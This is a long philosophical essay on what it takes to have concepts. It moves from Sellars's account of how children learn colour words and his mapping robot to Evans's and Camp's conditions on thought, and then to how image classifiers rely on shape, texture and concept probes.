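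Sellars had another reason for rejecting Firth's interpretation. Even if what Junior is directly aware of when he sees something red is in fact a sensation, it doesn't follow that he is aware of it *as* a sensation, or even as a way that things look. Sellars called the inference that he must be the most basic form of the myth of the given. Junior could have visual sensations for years without classifying anything as a sensation. That seems right, but Junior could also respond to red stuff for years without classifying anything as stuff, so Sellars too needs some reason to think that Junior's ur-concept is of stuff.

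The blog post *The Destruction and Reconstitution of Experience* argues that an ur-concept is a rudimentary concept that already depends on language but does not yet function fully in the space of reasons. If so, Junior has gone well beyond the baby who merely responds differently to red and green. This fits Sellars's view that discrimination is not enough for having a concept, but it leaves open how Junior learned to use "red" at all.

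### Why the child can't be obeying a rule

The rule "Call red things 'red'" can't explain how Junior learned the word, because he could obey it only if he could already recognise things as red. Sellars criticised the rules about seeing red for the same reason.

Putting the rule in other words only delays the problem. If we tell the child to say "red" when a thing is the colour of a ripe tomato, he needs the concepts of colour, ripeness and tomatoes. Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, asks how we can follow the rules for judging that something is crimson or smooth when we have no other words for analysing these properties. He points out that even if we could define some of them, we couldn't define them all, because the definitions would never end.

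The instruction to *call* things "red" leads to a different regress. Sellars set it out in "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), roughly as follows:

1. Learning a language is learning to obey the rules for using its expressions.
2. A rule for using an expression has to mention that expression. It therefore belongs to a metalanguage, a language for talking about the first one.
3. Nobody can obey a rule without understanding the language it is in.
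4. So to learn a language, one must already have learned a metalanguage, and to learn that, one must already have learned a language for talking about the metalanguage, and so on.

Nobody could then learn a first language. In an earlier essay, Sellars joked that God, on creating Adam, whispered to him that Adam would always recognise rules in what he did, "if only the rule to grope for rules to recognize". Unlike a baby, Adam must have started with enough language to understand the whisper.

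A child learning colour words must be doing something between obeying a rule and merely conforming to it. Requiring only conformity would stop the regress, since people can conform to rules they have never heard of, but Sellars's trained dog and an undamaged record-changer also conform to rules.

### Patterns and the people who teach them

In *Meaning as Functional Classification*, Sellars (1974) called behaviour "pattern-governed" when it shows a pattern because something has reinforced the tendency to fit the pattern and extinguished the tendency to depart from it. The creature need not intend to produce the pattern. He compared this with the dances of bees, in which a bee that has found flowers makes movements that lead other bees to them. The bee knows no rule for these movements, but they fit the pattern because natural selection favoured bees that danced this way.

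With a child, the parents do the selecting. Sellars explained how by distinguishing two sorts of rule. A rule about what one ought to *do* requires an agent to act in a certain way in given circumstances. "If she calls the tomato green, correct her" is an example, and only someone who can recognise those circumstances can obey it. A rule about what ought to *be* specifies only how things should be. Clocks ought to strike on the hour, for example, even though they can't obey rules. People also ought to feel sorrow for the bereaved, which nobody can do just by deciding to.

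O'Shea (2018), in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*, applies this to red apples. Other things being equal, it ought to be the case that English speakers respond to red apples with thoughts of the form "this red apple". The child's parents know this rule and infer from it that they ought to praise, repeat and correct. The child comes to satisfy the rule about what ought to be because her parents obey rules about what to do. Only the parents need the concept of red at this stage, so neither regress arises. The rule still helps explain why she says "red", because her parents had it in mind when they taught her.

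Even an adult's remark "This is red", when it is just a response to what she sees, is not an action in Sellars's sense, because people can choose whether to perform an action. In his example, someone who hears a noise can choose to check the next room for a burglar, but she can't simply choose to think that a burglar is there. Inferring is not an action either. Suppose Jones thinks that all men are mortal and infers that no non-mortals are men. Smith notes that he is entitled to say that all men are mortal, and that this entitles him to say that no non-mortals are men, so he says both. They end up with the same two sentences, but only Jones has inferred one from the other, while Smith has reasoned about what he may say. If everyone had to reason like Smith before inferring anything, nobody could ever start, because Smith's own reasoning contains an inference.

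This explains how someone can have a standard to meet before she understands it. But it doesn't yet distinguish the child from the record-changer, whose manufacturer also had a standard in mind. The pigeons in the breast-tissue experiment are even more like the child, since their trainers reinforced the right pecks.

For Sellars, the difference lies in how many kinds of pattern the child learns. She has to respond to things around her, and to some of her own states, with suitable words. Her sentences have to follow one another in patterns of valid inference. And what she says has to affect what she does, so that when she sincerely says "I will now raise my hand", she raises it. A child who only says "red" at the sight of tomatoes has begun to learn the responses, but not the inferences or the actions.

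Sellars thought that the combinations a speaker avoids matter even more than those she produces. If Tom makes the noises "It is not raining" but would also seriously announce that it is raining and not raining, he has not *said* that it is not raining. Until a child has learned which combinations to produce and which to avoid, Sellars wrote, we classify her noises as words only "by courtesy and anticipation".

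A child learns the patterns of word use together, trying many at once until they fit. Sellars denied that people learn a language in layers, starting with words for things, then adding "not" and "if", and then talk about words. A child who knows that "blue" is an answer to "What colour is it?", but gives it for the wrong things, is still fitting the patterns together. Eventually she can criticise other people's words and her own, and train others.

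But it is unclear how much of this she needs to have the concept of red. According to the 1974 essay, a beginning speaker's words have meaning as soon as the right regularities are in place, even if only her parents know the rules. That is less than Sellars had required of John in the necktie shop. The later account is more plausible for three-year-olds. It may also make it easier for a machine to have concepts, since an engineer could in principle build the same regularities into it.

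O'Shea points out that in 1953 Sellars claimed that the rules connecting words with one another completely determine a predicate's "conceptual status", and that applying "red" to red things is a further part of the word's meaning. On this version, the child's first achievement, saying "red" when she sees something red, contributes to the word's meaning but not to its conceptual status. Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars never clearly explains the nature of the moves and transitions on which his account of meaning depends. The complaint seems fair, because we need to know when a trained response of "red" is a move in the language and when it is only a noise, like the parrot's.

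### A sudden change, or something we can't yet describe

Sellars sometimes wrote as though conceptual thought began all at once. In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, he says that thinking involves measuring one's thoughts by standards of correctness, relevance and evidence. This requires a whole framework of concepts, and nobody could assemble it from parts that were already concepts beforehand. He concluded that the change from earlier patterns of behaviour was "a jump to a level of awareness which is irreducibly new".

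Sellars was writing about the origin of human beings, but the same reasoning applies to a child. If she can't have one concept without having many, she can't acquire them one at a time. She could still acquire them gradually, as a whole valley can grow light at dawn without any one field becoming fully light before the others. Her words for colours, lamps and toys could all be rudimentary at first and improve together. The ur-concept fits this picture better than it fits a sudden jump. Sellars added that the discontinuity, though irreducible in our ordinary conception of human beings, would in a sense be reducible in a scientific one.

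Davidson also thought that there is a real difference between having thoughts and having none. Like Sellars, he held that thoughts come in large groups. In a passage that Butterfill reproduces in a lecture handout, Davidson argues that even to wonder whether a gun is loaded, one must believe, for example, that a gun is a weapon and a more or less enduring physical object. But in "The Emergence of Thought" he wrote that there are stages between having no thoughts and having them. In his view, we have many vocabularies for mindless nature and another for thought and intentional action, but "what we lack is a way of describing what is in between" (quoted in Butterfill, *Davidson's Challenge*).

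Davidson explained that when we say a creature discriminates colours, we mean that if it sees colours we find similar, it reacts in ways we find similar. So if we report that a baby discriminates red things, we have said how her responses match our classification of things as red, but not whether she classifies anything herself.

Our lack of words may be only temporary. Butterfill remarks that common sense and theory mostly give us tools for describing fully developed adults, so unsurprisingly they work badly for infants, and he thinks philosophers can help. Rakoczy (2010) is more critical, objecting that Davidson and Brandom recognise nothing worth calling "cognitive" between the rusting of iron and the conversation of adults. The development of thought then becomes a single big mystery, because there are no half-formed minds to study. This is a little unfair to Davidson, who accepted that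 there are stages in between, but being told that these stages can't be described is very little help to someone studying two-year-olds.

Pérez makes a more limited criticism in *Is Thought Without Language Possible?* Davidson holds that every thought is subject to norms and depends on many other thoughts. She thinks this conception suits questions about knowledge but can't explain how thought emerged, so she looks for continuities instead. One can accept her criticism and still use Davidson's standard to describe the adult at the end of that development.

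### More of a concept, or more abilities

If thought develops continuously, perhaps having a concept is a matter of degree. A child who knows that red things aren't green, but not that scarlet things are red, would have more of the concept than a parrot and less than her mother. This fits well with how children seem to learn, but it is harder to compare people who are good at different things. Anna can sort a hundred shades of red without a mistake but can draw hardly any conclusions from the fact that something is red. Ben often confuses red with green because his colour vision is poor, but he knows that scarlet is a kind of red, that mixing red paint with white makes pink, and that he should ask somebody else before he buys a red tie. Neither obviously has more of the concept, unless we have already decided how much sorting and inferring count for.

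We could describe each ability separately instead of looking for one line between thinkers and everything else. McGinn, in *Developmental Philosophy of Mind*, suggests an order in which such abilities evolved. Perception comes before memory, which keeps what an animal perceived after the thing itself has gone. Imagination then draws on memory, so that an animal can picture its usual prey when none is around. McGinn offers this partly as conjecture, but the abilities are clearly different, and each makes the animal less dependent on what is in front of it.

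A child also uses several abilities in dealing with red things. She can pick out the red ball, remember which cupboard it is in, be surprised when a blue one comes out, and tell her brother that a ball can't be red and green all over. A psychologist could test each ability without deciding which of them amounts to having the concept. That would be enough for many scientific purposes, and it would avoid a lot of argument about words.

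A list of abilities leaves out how they fit together. A concept was meant to be something a person can use in different thoughts. Suppose one part of a child's brain sorts red balls, while another answers questions about the word "red", and neither affects the other. She could choose the red ball and say that red things are coloured, but she could not conclude that *this* ball is coloured from seeing that it is red. To think of the ball as red, she must be able to draw that conclusion from what she sees. This connection could be added to the list, but it would be unlike the other items, because without it they would not be abilities to do different things with the same concept.

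### Why a vague line is still a line

Nobody can name the day on which a child gets the concept of red, but it doesn't follow that there is no real difference between having the concept and lacking it. Suppose that Emma lacks the concept when she is 180 days old, and that one day never makes the difference, so that if she lacks it on any given day, she lacks it on the next. After 2,010 such steps, we would have to conclude that she still lacks it on day 2,190, when she is about six and is arguing about whether a scarlet jumper is red.

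The argument must be wrong. We could just as well start from the six-year-old, who has the concept, and go back one day at a time until we had proved that she had it at 180 days. Similar arguments would show that no child ever grows up and that it never gets dark. Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong. Some think there is a precise day on which Emma gets the concept, although nobody could find out which. Others think it is neither true nor false on some days that she has it. On either view, she can lack the concept at six months and have it at six years.

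On the second horn of the dilemma, people who reject the sorting view must say what separates conceptual thought from discrimination. Their account can allow for borderline cases, so they don't have to say exactly when conceptual thought begins.

The boundary between day and night is vague, but we know what changes between them. It gets darker as the sun sinks further below the horizon, so we can tell which of two moments is closer to night without agreeing on when night begins. We know that Emma is closer to having the concept at three than at one, but only because she is older. Her age doesn't help us compare her with a pigeon that sorts breast tissue or a parrot that has learned to say "coloured" after "red". To rank them, we need to know what Emma was getting more of that brought her closer to having the concept.

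## The robot that maps its surroundings

A two-year-old who saw her red ball go into a cupboard yesterday can walk straight to the cupboard today. A record-changer can't do anything like this, because once a new disc has moved the feeler, nothing in the machine depends on the size of the last one. So as Emma grows, one thing she gets more of is a lasting record of her surroundings, including things she can't currently see, which helps her get what she wants.

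Sellars thought a machine could have such a record too. In "Being and Being Known" (1960) he imagined an "anthropoid robot of the future" that sends out high-frequency radiation, rather like radar. The echoes depend on the layout of its surroundings and its own body. As the robot wanders, it prints what it detects on a tape, in short "sentences" that each give a kind of event, a place and a time.

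Koons and Sachs (2022), in *The Role of Picturing in Sellars’s Practical Philosophy*, quote his account of what happens next. Suppose the tape contains several entries for lightning, each paired with an entry for thunder a little later and a little way off, and none paired with silence, which Sellars calls "peace". The robot then prints a generalisation:

whenever lightning at p, t; thunder at p + Δp, t + Δt

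Here p is a place, t is a time, and Δp and Δt are the distance and the delay between the flash and the thunder. If the tape later records lightning followed by peace, the wiring cancels the generalisation. The robot also has built-in "resolutions" of the form "Whenever I am in circumstances C, I shall do A". When its entries match C, it prints "I shall now do A" and does A.

Sellars put words like "observations", "inferences" and "conduct" in quotation marks. He wrote that if we allowed ourselves to talk about the robot in human terms, we would say that it "finds out more and more about the world". An engineer could describe the same events as currents in a circuit. Sellars accepted both descriptions and tried to explain how they relate.

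### What makes the tape a picture

Sellars called the relation between the tape and the robot's surroundings "picturing". The patterns on the tape correspond to things around the robot, but correspondence alone doesn't make a map, because it is too easy to find. Five pebbles on a windowsill can be paired with five houses in a street in 120 ways. Even if neighbouring pebbles must go with neighbouring houses, two pairings remain, since either end of the row could be the north end. The pebbles become a map only when somebody uses them as one, for instance by moving the third pebble when the people in the third house go away, and checking the pebbles before delivering the milk.

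The patterns on the robot's tape picture its surroundings because of how the robot itself adds, scans and responds to them, so the tape doesn't need a separate user. Sellars offered "a distant analogy", the groove of a phonograph record, which pictures music only because of how people make and play records. The record therefore comes closer to picturing something than the record changer does.

A picture also has reusable parts. On a road map, the size of the circle for Urbana, Illinois, can show the city's population, while the circle's position shows how far the city is from Chicago. Sellars invented a language called Jumblese that works like this throughout. It has names but no words such as "is red". A name in bold type represents a thing as red, a name in italics represents it as brown, and one name above another represents the first thing as on top of the second. If a red tomato rots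 and turns brown, we write the same name in italics instead of bold. By contrast, the three "beliefs" we could attribute to the record-changer had no common part that stood for the disc.

Picturing is supposed to be a natural relation, like being heavier than something. Such relations either hold or don't, so Sellars had to explain how a picture could be *incorrect*. He answered that wherever people accept a principle of correctness, what they do also shows a regularity, and picturing consists of regularities of this kind. That explains how correct use can leave traces in nature, but it doesn't yet show what goes wrong for the owner of a bad map.

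Koons and Sachs give a more helpful example. Isabella is in Urbana, and her map shows Chicago to the south when it is to the north. She drives south expecting to reach Chicago but doesn't get there. Her map needs revising because it didn't get her where she wanted to go, and she can find this out without first comparing the whole map with the world.

Similarly, the robot's generalisation leads to an entry for thunder, and its detectors then produce an entry for peace at the same place and time. The wiring treats these entries as incompatible, so the robot can respond to the conflict without an owner hearing that anything is wrong. This resembles the internal standard against which Allen wanted an animal to check its responses. Turner and Wasserman's model of a pigeon also had an error signal, but its errors were about rewards rather than the weather.

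When the robot detects lightning but no thunder, its wiring always cancels the generalisation that thunder follows lightning. It would discard this good rule even if mud had blocked its sound detector, whereas a person who saw lightning and heard nothing might remember that she was wearing earplugs. Sellars said that empirical knowledge can put any claim in jeopardy, but the robot, as wired so far, can do this only to its generalisations.

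### Why picturing is not meaning

Sellars thought that even a very good picture doesn't amount to meaning. He distinguished picturing from signifying, which is what we attribute to a word or a thought when we say what it means. When we say that the French word "et" means *and*, he thought, we are classifying "et" by its role, which is the same as that of "and" in English. Nelson's example counts against the view, held by many philosophers, that meaning is a relation between a word and something in the world, because there is no object called "and" for "et" to stand for. Sellars said the same about "rouge" and "red", although there we are more tempted to look for an object, redness, that both words stand for.

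Picturing connects a system causally with its surroundings, while signifying concerns the role of a word or thought among others. Sellars thought we need both, because the roles of our thoughts would not connect them to the world unless some of those thoughts also pictured it. But picturing can occur without signifying. Sellars located picturing in the nervous system and expected "recent cybernetic theory" to explain how it works.

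Sachs argues in *A Cybernetic Theory of Persons* that cybernetics is the key to what Sellars meant by picturing. Cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s, was the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system compares what it is doing with what it should be doing and uses the difference to correct itself. For example, a guided missile that drifts to the left moves its fins to bring it back. Sachs concludes that picturing consists of updating inner states through feedback loops, so the robot's map depends on its having a body that moves about and detects the results.

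Feedback distinguishes Sellars's robot from the record-changer, in which nothing checks where the needle comes down after the feeler stops. But feedback can't fully explain why the robot has a map, because a thermostat has feedback and no map. The comparison with records doesn't fit very well either. Sachs claims that the groove pictures the music because of the feedback involved in making and playing records, but the groove doesn't change if the record sounds wrong. Feedback seems to explain how a system keeps its map accurate, but to have a map at all, the system must also have lasting states that it can combine and consult.

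If to say what a word means is to classify its role, we could try to write a dictionary for the patterns on the robot's tape. We would observe what the robot responds to and what it then prints and does, and match each pattern with the English word whose role is most similar. Sachs thinks that we may ascribe meaning to the robot to the extent that we can do this, and that the purpose of doing it is to cooperate. Yet things can work together or interfere with each other without meaning anything. A heater set to 22 degrees and an air conditioner set to 20 will run against each other all day. Sachs could reply that neither has a model of the room, which is true, but then meaning depends more on having a model than on cooperation.

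He also requires a group whose members correct one another, which a solitary robot would not have. A bat that lunges at a mosquito and misses has made a mistake in a broad sense, but it has not broken any rule that bats hold one another to. A person who calls an alligator a crocodile has used a word wrongly, and other people can correct her. This is close to Brandom's view that making a claim means taking on a commitment. On this view, the robot pictures lightning very well, but its pattern for lightning doesn't mean *lightning* until the robot belongs to such a group.

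### Smoke and fire

In 1956 Sellars claimed that all awareness is a linguistic affair, which left him little to say about a dog that knows its way home. He had long been interested in the psychologist Edward Tolman, who argued from experiments with rats in mazes that an animal has a map-like model of its environment, which it tests and revises. In *Mental events* (1981), written for a 1980 symposium in Detroit, Sellars attributed "representational systems" to animals. An animal's state represents something only if it belongs to a system of dispositions through which the animal "constructs maps of itself in its environment" and locates itself and its behaviour on them. By this standard, rusting iron and the imaginary parrot that says "red" don't represent anything.

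Sellars then divided representational systems by how they get from one state to another. When a deer smells smoke, a state that represents smoke here leads to one that represents fire nearby, and the deer moves away. Sellars called this a Humean inference, after David Hume, who held that experience makes us pass by habit from a cause to the idea of its effect. The deer's transitions fit the generalisation that where there is smoke there is fire, but none of its states represents that generalisation.

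A forest ranger can reason differently:

1. Wherever there is smoke, there is fire nearby.
2. There is smoke in the next valley.
3. So there is fire in or near the next valley.

Sellars called this an Aristotelian inference. It uses a logical word, "wherever", which functions like "all". With "not", the ranger can also use the first premise in the other direction. If she knows there is no fire nearby, she can conclude that the grey stuff over the lake is not smoke and is perhaps mist. The deer might learn to ignore mist, but it would have to learn this separately from its habit of running from smoke.

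The two also respond differently to exceptions. Suppose the ranger visits a theatre where a machine produces smoke without fire. One case is enough to show her that her first premise is false, and she can replace it with a premise about smoke outdoors. A false alarm only weakens a habit. In the learning rule that fits the pigeons so well, with a learning rate of 0.1, one false alarm would reduce the strength of a single connection between smoke and fire from 0.9 to 0.81.

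However, people need habits too. Koons and Sachs use a dog called Fido to explain a difficulty that Lewis Carroll pointed out. Someone infers that Fido is a mammal because Fido is a dog. If this is good reasoning only when she adds the premise "If Fido is a dog, then Fido is a mammal", she will need another premise to get from those two to the conclusion, and so on without end. At some point she must draw the conclusion without adding a premise. So the ranger also makes some transitions in her reasoning without consulting a rule. Unlike the deer, she can put a transition into words, doubt it and make an exception to it.

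The 1960 robot's tape has a mark that we can translate as "whenever", though we don't have to. The mark does much of what the English word does, since it covers places where the robot has never recorded lightning and a single counterexample cancels it. If logical words distinguish conceptual thought from mere representation, Sellars's robot has a better claim to concepts than the deer.

But logical operations are easy to build into machines. A simple circuit can make a burglar alarm sound when the door is open and the owner has *not* typed in the code. The alarm has "and" and "not" in some sense, but it has no map of the house. The ranger's use of logical words is impressive because she can apply them to so many other thoughts.

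### Putting thoughts together in new ways

The Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition on thought that he called the generality constraint. Someone who can think that the kettle is hot and that the bath is cold must also be able to think that the kettle is cold and that the bath is hot. To think that the kettle is hot, she uses an ability to think of the kettle and an ability to think of things as hot, and she can use each without the other. Evans didn't extend the constraint to combinations that make no sense, such as the kettle being a prime number.

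The record-changer doesn't meet the condition. It responds to a 12-inch record on Monday and a 10-inch one on Tuesday, but it has no state that stands for either particular record. It therefore has nothing to combine with "10-inch" to form a thought about Monday's record.

An engineer could easily improve the machine by putting a barcode on each of the owner's 50 records and adding a scanner. One dial would then turn to the record's number and another to its size. If record 7 is a 12-inch and record 8 a 10-inch, the dials can also show record 7 with "10-inch", and will do so if someone breaks an inch off its rim. With 50 positions on one dial and three on the other, there are 150 combinations. Few people would conclude that the changer now has concepts. This is consistent with Evans's claim, because he was giving a necessary condition for being a thinker, not a sufficient one. But it means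 that the ability to recombine states can't be all that separates thought from sorting.

Sellars's robot recombines on a larger scale. With ten kinds of event and a thousand places, it could print 10,000 sentences about a single moment. But what it prints depends on what it has detected or inferred. It would have printed "thunder" for a place if there had been thunder there, just as the dials would have shown "10-inch" if the record had been broken. A person, by contrast, can think of a kettle as cold while pouring boiling water from it.

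### Thinking about what isn't there

The American philosopher Elisabeth Camp adds the condition that this example suggests. For her, a thinker has concepts if it can recombine its ways of representing things and can entertain many of the resulting thoughts when it isn't confronted with what they represent. Camp doesn't think this takes language, so an animal could meet her condition. Price made a similar point when he distinguished recognition from conceptual thinking.

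A record-changer responds to discs only when its feeler touches one. In the version with lamps, the owner's button merely replaced the record as the stimulus.

The robot does better because its entry for lightning lasts after the sky has gone dark, and it prints an entry for thunder before any thunder comes. But its tape can record only what it takes to be so and what it is about to do. Suppose it has to choose between two roads to a charging station. It would be useful to work out what would happen on each before setting off. But if it printed "I am on the north road" just to see what followed, the rest of its wiring would treat this as its actual position and might act on it.

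An engineer could deal with this by adding a second tape that is disconnected from the robot's wheels. The robot would copy its map there, change one entry, let its "inferences" run and compare the results. It could then represent itself as being on the north road while standing still, or represent a flooded bridge on a dry road. It would do this whenever it had a choice to make, without anyone pressing a button. Even if its need for power prompted this, we wouldn't have to conclude that it was only responding to a stimulus, since we don't conclude that about people when hunger prompts them to think about supper.

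This robot seems to meet both Evans's condition and Camp's. It could do so without "all" or "not", since a map of roads and bridges, plus a way to try out changes to it, would be enough for simple planning. An animal that planned its routes might therefore have concepts by Camp's standard even if it made only Humean inferences.

### A second line

Rakoczy complains that Davidson and Brandom leave a gap between rusting iron and adult conversation. Maps help to answer this complaint, because an animal with a map falls within the gap. It does more than discriminate, since it can use what it detected an hour ago to reach something it can't detect now. We can say this without crediting it with the ranger's thoughts about smoke.

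The same dilemma arises for mapping, however. If having a map of one's surroundings and acting on it is enough for having concepts, then Sellars's robot has them. If it isn't enough, a rat in a maze doesn't have concepts just because it has a map, and we still need to know what else the ranger has. The middle ground therefore leaves the dilemma unresolved and requires a second distinction, between mapping and conceptual thought. Proposals for drawing that distinction disagree about particular cases. A criterion based on logical words includes the robot but excludes the deer. Camp's condition includes the robot only once it has the second tape. Sachs's emphasis on mutual correction excludes even that robot if it is alone.

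Nelson instead treats awareness of abstract relations as the mark of having concepts. A map in the style of Jumblese has no symbol for sameness itself, but a crow limited to such a map could still match a large oval with a large triangle by looking for another "bold" item. It could not match one pair of different shapes with another, because the pairs need have no feature in common. Since crows and Amazon parrots have succeeded at matching pairs, Nelson concludes that they have concepts. This argument depends on picturing being the only alternative to having a concept, but the bar that joined the record-changer's two feelers suggests that it isn't, since the bar responds to sameness without being a picture of anything.

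Of these conditions, Camp's is the closest to what concepts were supposed to explain. Someone who thinks that the neighbour's dog is asleep can also think of it as awake, or wonder whether it descends from wolves, whatever the dog is doing. Logical words greatly extend what she can do with such thoughts, but the burglar alarm example suggests that these words matter because of the thoughts they connect. If this is right, it need not be embarrassing to accept that a machine has concepts. Although the claim was absurd for a phonograph, it is not obviously absurd for a robot that compares two roads before choosing one. Being alive would not by itself give a rat that did the same a better claim to having concepts.

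Someone who agrees with Sachs or Brandom can still say the robot lacks thoughts, because nobody holds it to any standard. Suppose several robots exchange tapes, challenge one another's entries and withdraw their own when they can't defend them. If they still lack thoughts because they only behave as though they were bound by rules, the same doubt applies to people. Nelson describes a "normative zombie", which acts exactly as we do although nothing it does counts as following or breaking a rule. If such zombies were possible, we couldn't tell whether our neighbours were zombies. To avoid that conclusion, one must accept that being bound by a rule makes some difference to what a system does, and an engineer could then try to build a robot that behaves that way.

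## Image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and scores every label on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "Indian elephant". Like the record-changer, and unlike Sellars's robot, it keeps no record of what it has already dealt with. But it acquired its responses from more than a million photographs, without a purpose-built cat detector, and it can correctly label cats that are asleep, half hidden or facing away. If the record-changer lacks concepts only because it is crude, a classifier should have a stronger claim to them.

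### From pixels to labels

*Empiricism without Magic* (Buckner 2018) explains how convolutional neural networks, the most successful classifiers of the 2010s, work. A colour picture 224 pixels square enters the network as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The first layer moves small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. Suppose a filter has three rows, each with the weights −1, 0 and 1, and lies over a patch that is dark on the left (0.1) and bright on the right (0.9). The network multiplies each weight by the brightness beneath it and adds the results to get 2.4. An evenly lit patch gives 0, and the network replaces any negative total with 0, so this filter responds to vertical edges with the dark side on the left.

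A step called pooling then passes on only the largest response from each small neighbourhood, so that it matters less exactly where the edge was. Later layers treat the results in the same way, and come to respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The last layer has a set of weights for each label, which it uses to add up the evidence into a score s. The usual way to turn the scores into shares that add up to 1 is

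p(label) = e^s(label) / sum of e^s over all labels

If the only labels were "tabby cat", "grey fox" and "Indian elephant", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their shares would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Training adjusts the weights. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has about 25.6 million of them, and its usual training set, ImageNet, has about 1.3 million photographs with 1,000 labels. In the last layer, the standard rule is

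Δw = α(t − p)h

where h is the strength of a feature, p is the share the network gave the label, t is 1 for the label that people chose and 0 for every other, and α sets the speed of learning. This is almost the same as the rule for the model pigeon. But the network also passes the error back to the earlier layers and adjusts their filters to reduce it. Unlike the model pigeon, it therefore develops its own features.

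Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, and the classifier simply discriminates. It gives each label a share of a fixed total, so the share for "cat" can rise only if others fall. This happens even when the photograph shows a cat and a dog, so it doesn't mean that "cat" rules out "dog" for the classifier. Nor does the classifier infer "cat" from "tabby cat". To compare networks with people who were choosing among 16 broad categories, researchers had to convert the networks' answers using a database of word meanings, which contained the inference from "tabby cat" to "cat".

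### A cat with an elephant's skin

In ordinary photographs, the things shaped like cats are also the things with cats' fur, so a network's success doesn't show whether it is responding to shape or fur. This is the coextension problem. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, using a program that repaints one picture in the style of another. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time and ResNet-50's 22.1 per cent. The figures for three other networks ranged from 17.2 to 42.9 per cent.

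Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the right label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81 per cent of the time. It had the same design and labels as the first network, but its "cat" response picked out a different class. Like Fodor's imaginary person in a world where only dogs bark, the first network could sort very well by a property that merely accompanied the one its trainers had in mind.

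Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, questioned whether texture was that property. They pointed out that the elephant skin also filled the background, and that people had answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. They therefore removed one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away fine texture, and 83 per cent when they cut each picture into nine squares and shuffled them. With 36 squares it kept only 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent. The researchers concluded that the network relied mainly on the shapes of small parts.

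A ResNet-50 had already classified most of the pictures very confidently, so the figures might differ for harder ones. Smoothing also leaves some texture behind. Even so, these results show that asking whether classifiers rely on shape or texture was too simple. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same kind of network on medical images, it relied more on colour, and with aerial and satellite images it relied more on texture. The features a classifier relies on depend heavily on which ones happen to go with the labels in its training pictures.

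### The same pieces, rearranged

More recent vision networks often use a different design, the transformer, which lets distant parts of a picture affect one another directly. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network scored only if it got both pictures right, which random guessing among the nine categories would do about once in 81 attempts.

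| Network | How it learned | ImageNet accuracy | Both pictures right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33, which combines evidence only from small patches | From labels | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | From labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, a transformer | From pictures alone | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, a transformer | By matching pictures with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |

ResNet-50 scored 16.7 per cent, while the best networks came close to human scores. The second and fourth networks in the table label ordinary photographs almost equally well, so you can't tell from their accuracy that they do it so differently. Training on repainted pictures, which had made networks classify by shape rather than texture, barely raised this score. But when Doshi and colleagues limited each patch in the middle layers of DINOv2 to information from its near neighbours, the score fell sharply,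 which shows that the network had been using the arrangement of the whole picture.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found another problem with the original test. A network that recognises 80 per cent of the shapes and 20 per cent of the textures gets the same result as one that recognises 8 and 2 per cent. They made clear pictures of shapes and of textures and scored each separately. All six of the large networks they tested, from the DINOv2 and OpenCLIP families, favoured shape. However, they used objects such as clocks and hourglasses for shape, and strawberries and brain coral for texture. Their test shows what information a network can use, but not whether shape or texture guides its response to cats.

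Better training and design have clearly made some networks respond to features more like those people respond to. But this doesn't show that they have the concept of a cat. Allen and Hauser's man who picks out distributors by their shape does not yet have the concept of a distributor, and a network that identifies cats by shape instead of fur does no more than he does. Someone who learns that the cat on a wall is made of bronze will stop expecting it to jump down, but the classifier never had such an expectation.

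### What researchers call concepts

Perhaps we should look for concepts inside the network instead of in its labels. Researchers who do this often say they have found a "concept", such as the concept of stripes, and mean a direction in the network's activity. If a layer produces 768 numbers for each patch of a picture, we can treat them as a point in a space with 768 dimensions. Moving in one direction through that space changes the numbers in fixed proportions.

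Researchers can find such a direction by training a probe. They collect pictures of striped things and of other things, record the activity that each picture produces in one layer, and fit a simple classifier that separates the two groups. The direction that best separates them is the supposed concept. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues called such directions "concept activation vectors". Researchers can then test whether a small move in the "striped" direction raises the network's score for "zebra".

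A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone choosing stripes beforehand. In the version that *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes, a small extra network turns the 768 numbers, x, into 8,192 others, z, and then tries to reconstruct x from z:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
x̂ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the numbers that training adjusts, so as to minimise

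(mean squared difference between x̂ and x) + λ × (mean size of the numbers in z)

The first part rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second rewards small values in z, so the autoencoder tends to describe each patch with only a few active features, and λ sets the weight of this second part. If the pictures that activate a feature most strongly all show stripes, researchers call it a feature for stripes. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) lists object parts, textures and attributes among the "interpretable concepts" that researchers try to recover from vision networks in this way. It also notes the lack of tests on complex pictures for which the right answers are known.

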